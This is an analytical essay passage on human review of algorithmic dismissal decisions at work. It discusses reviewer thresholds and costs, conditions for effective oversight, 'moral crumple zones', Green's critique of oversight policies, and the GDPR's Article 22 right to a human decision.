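A neutral reviewer has no financial stake in either side, and he can question a target or a fraud rule that the employer's own staff would have to defend. Both sides may also find it easier to accept a decision against them if he makes it.

Even so, he may not use the 22 per cent threshold, because his threshold depends on the standard he has to apply. If he may overturn only decisions that no reasonable employer could have made, he will uphold many dismissals that he would not have ordered himself. If the employer has to prove the allegation on the balance of probabilities, the reviewer will reverse whenever he thinks a mistake is at least as likely as not, a threshold of 50 per cent. A union or legislature that wins a neutral reviewer therefore gains less than it seems if the employer writes the standard.

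The usual objection to neutral review is its cost. Suppose that a review costs $2,000 and that the reviewer never reinstates the wrong person. With the losses in the example, each wrongful dismissal he corrects saves the employer and the worker $35,000 between them, so the reviews are worth their cost if he corrects one wrongful dismissal in every 17 cases. But the employer saves only $5,000 of that. An employer that pays for the reviews itself recovers the cost only if at least two in every five dismissals are mistakes that the reviewer corrects. An employer that considers only its own costs and savings will therefore refuse to pay for reviews that are worthwhile overall, which is a good reason for a law or a collective agreement to require them or to spread the cost.

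Delay is harder to justify to someone without an income. An arbitrator who takes two months to hear a case is of limited help to a worker who can't pay next month's rent, unless the worker keeps her job or pay in the meantime.

An outside reviewer may also depend on the employer to explain the records, and will then hear only the employer's version unless a representative argues the worker's side. Impartiality therefore helps a worker more when someone speaks for her. A reviewer who wants future work also has a reason to favour the employer, since a company may choose arbitrators hundreds of times while a dismissed worker may do so only once. It helps if a union or a public body has an equal say in the choice.

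### Whose intentions count as fitting

Research on human oversight usually asks what a person can do and what she knows. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add the question of what she wants. In their view, a person who oversees a system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
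- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do what her role requires.

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. They define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, and treat it as a matter of degree. How much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting.

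They illustrate the last condition with a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, and uses them to do harm, so more authority or better information would only help him do more of it.

Divided loyalty is less clear-cut than racism. Intentions are fitting if they suit the role, and at work the employer usually writes the job description. If the employer makes the reviewer's job to prevent losses from fraud, a reviewer with a threshold of 67 per cent has fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer should aim to reduce risks while taking the interests of users and other stakeholders into account "in a suitable way". This rules out ignoring the worker completely, but any threshold between 22 and 67 per cent could count as "suitable".

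For some systems, the EU's AI Act defines the aim of human oversight as preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. At work, these are mainly risks to the people whom the system manages. An overseer who gave their interests no weight would arguably have the wrong aim under the Act, even if he served his employer faithfully. But the Act doesn't specify how much weight is enough, and someone who reviews a single dismissal may not count as an overseer. A standard of proof for each dismissal would settle far more than a general instruction to consider everyone's interests.

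Even a well-meaning reviewer may have two conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to invite only the best applicants to interviews and must also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If he can correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable, he has to do one of his duties badly. A manager who must meet a target for reducing fraud and also hear couriers' appeals has the same problem. His employer could solve it by giving the appeals to someone without that target, even if that person also works for the company.

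Having to justify overrides may make a reviewer more careful, but it may also make him give up on a case when his doubts are sound but hard to put into words. Faas and colleagues, writing about interfaces for overseers, accept that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. They think satisfying and motivating work makes good intentions more likely. Such work should help with boredom, but it won't make a reviewer count losses that his employer has told him to ignore.

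### Correcting, explaining, respecting and taking the blame

Catching mistakes is only one possible reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind, often without saying so. Besides correcting the system, the person might take over when it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear responsibility. The person might also show that somebody has done something about the risk, slow the process down, keep a job that a machine would otherwise take, or help people use the system. The paper leaves aside who this person should be, but the roles suit different people.

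Correcting a result requires the power to change it, and there are three kinds of correction. If a broken scanner recorded idle time that never happened, the reviewer corrects an error of fact. If a worker was slow because she was training a new colleague, the reviewer corrects for a record that is accurate but misleading in her case. If the score is lower for everyone over 60, the reviewer has to correct a bias that may not be visible in a single worker's file.

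Crootof and colleagues describe Michigan's use of software called MIDAS to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. It accused people and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. People may have reviewed a different mix of cases, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of review exactly. Both error rates are appalling, and the second shows how much harm can remain after a person has checked.

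To give reasons, a reviewer must understand the decision but doesn't need the power to change it. The employer's own manager is better placed to do this than an arbitrator, because the manager should know why the company dismissed someone, while an arbitrator can only reconstruct the reasons. But the manager may invent a respectable reason afterwards. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. A human signature may therefore make a dismissal look more legitimate even if the person who signed can't explain the score.

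Dignity is harder to assign to anyone. Some people believe that a decision by software alone treats a person as an object, and that a decision shows respect if a human makes it. A more modest view is that a worker keeps her dignity when she can tell her side to someone who has to take it seriously. On the first view, a human signature would show respect even if nobody had thought about the decision, which seems a poor kind of respect. On the second, a manager who has to face the worker and answer her may do more for her dignity than a fair arbitrator who never meets her. But he must be willing to change his mind, because otherwise the conversation humiliates her again.

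A person can take the blame for a decision without having any power over it. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for a person whose function is to absorb legal and moral responsibility. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) develops a related idea. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

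One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't directly display the water level in a crucial tank, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators' actions did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with filters.

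A reviewer of dismissals could end up in the same position. Suppose his employer gives him two minutes per file, and he approves the dismissal of a worker whose scanner was broken. When a newspaper reports the case, the company announces that an employee failed to follow its review procedure, and it disciplines him. The software and the two-minute limit stay in place. The worker can usually still hold the employer liable for the dismissal, but blaming the reviewer can help the company avoid scrutiny of the system.

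The experience may also change how reviewers see their work. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less, and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and a drone's crash, than participants who had a choice. Their judgment was reasonable, but an employer that gives its reviewers no real choice can expect them to feel less responsible for what happens to the workers.

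Some lawmakers have tried to protect people in this position. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes a Californian bill, AB 2575, that would shield health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. An early version of another bill, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance measures that push workers to accept a system's recommendations. For dismissals, such a ban seems more useful than a liability shield, since it deals with the pressure before anyone is harmed. A complete shield would also protect a reviewer who had time, evidence and authority but still didn't open the file, and who therefore deserves some of the blame.

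### Whether review makes bad software respectable

Requiring review might do harm if review often fails. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and found that they relied on people to correct algorithms, although most research suggests that people can't do this reliably. Green argues that such policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and that they shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

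Green's example of the second problem is the arrest of an innocent man in Detroit after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. The detective should have checked the match, but the department had chosen to keep using a system that the chief himself admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

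Part of Green's argument would hold even if reviewers were excellent. Suppose a warehouse's reviewer catches every error caused by a broken scanner. She would still confirm the dismissal of everyone who missed an impossible target, because the software measured their work correctly. Her accuracy would then make the system harder to criticise. Green concludes that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

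Green would require public agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. A private firm has no electorate, so its nearest equivalent to an elected body is a works council with the kind of powers German works councils have over monitoring software.

These are serious objections to relying on review alone, but they are weaker arguments against having review at all. Green doesn't propose simply removing the human and letting algorithms run unsupervised. A reviewer who corrects 40 of 100 wrongful dismissals saves 40 people's jobs, and those workers shouldn't have to wait for someone to redesign the software.

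Employers also probably do not need a review rule as an excuse to use algorithmic management. In the OECD's survey, it was more common in the United States than in Europe, although American workers had no general right to a human decision, so oversight rules can hardly explain the difference. Green's argument is more convincing after a scandal, when a company can point to its reviewer to justify keeping its software. A law could make that defence harder by requiring any employer that relies on human review to publish how many planted errors its reviewers catch, since a low number would be evidence against both the review and the system.

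### Whether there should be a general right to a human decision

Adams-Prassl has moved from doubting the general right in Article 22 of the GDPR to rejecting it. *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) examines the reasons for such a right, from making decisions accurate to protecting dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl would replace it with ways for people to influence automated decisions before, after and above the loop. In an interview in the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*, Adams-Prassl says that a human in the loop may be a good start but often won't work, because it doesn't necessarily protect anyone from bias or error.

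The strength of this criticism depends on what the right includes. *The right to human decision*, a paper on law and ethics, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether. It also warns that the line between human and machine decisions is already unclear and will become less clear as people make decisions together with AI.

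The experiments on reviewers count most against the idea that a human decision is better in itself, which a right to opt out or to exclude machines tends to assume. If people often decide worse than the software, a worker who insists on a human may get a less accurate decision. Opting out is also awkward at work, because an employer may suspect that someone who refuses to be scored has something to hide.

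A right to contest a decision doesn't depend on that assumption. The worker need only show that a person who hears her can learn information the software lacked. Adams-Prassl wants to keep this right, so much of the disagreement is about whether one rule should cover every kind of decision. The contradictory rulings on Article 22 support Adams-Prassl's position on that point.

The general right is still defensible as a fallback. Platform workers in the EU are getting specific rules, but warehouse employees are not yet. Until they get them, Article 22 is one of the few provisions they can use against dismissal by software alone. Repealing it before designing a replacement would leave them with less protection in the meantime.

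Dignity gives another reason for caution. If a worker has a claim to an answer from someone with power over her job, statistics on accuracy can't show that the claim is mistaken, only that honouring it has drawbacks, such as more wrong decisions or slower ones. But the argument from dignity requires a reviewer who listens to the worker and can act on what she says. It doesn't support the practice that Article 22 has often allowed, in which an employee whom the worker never meets approves the software's decision.
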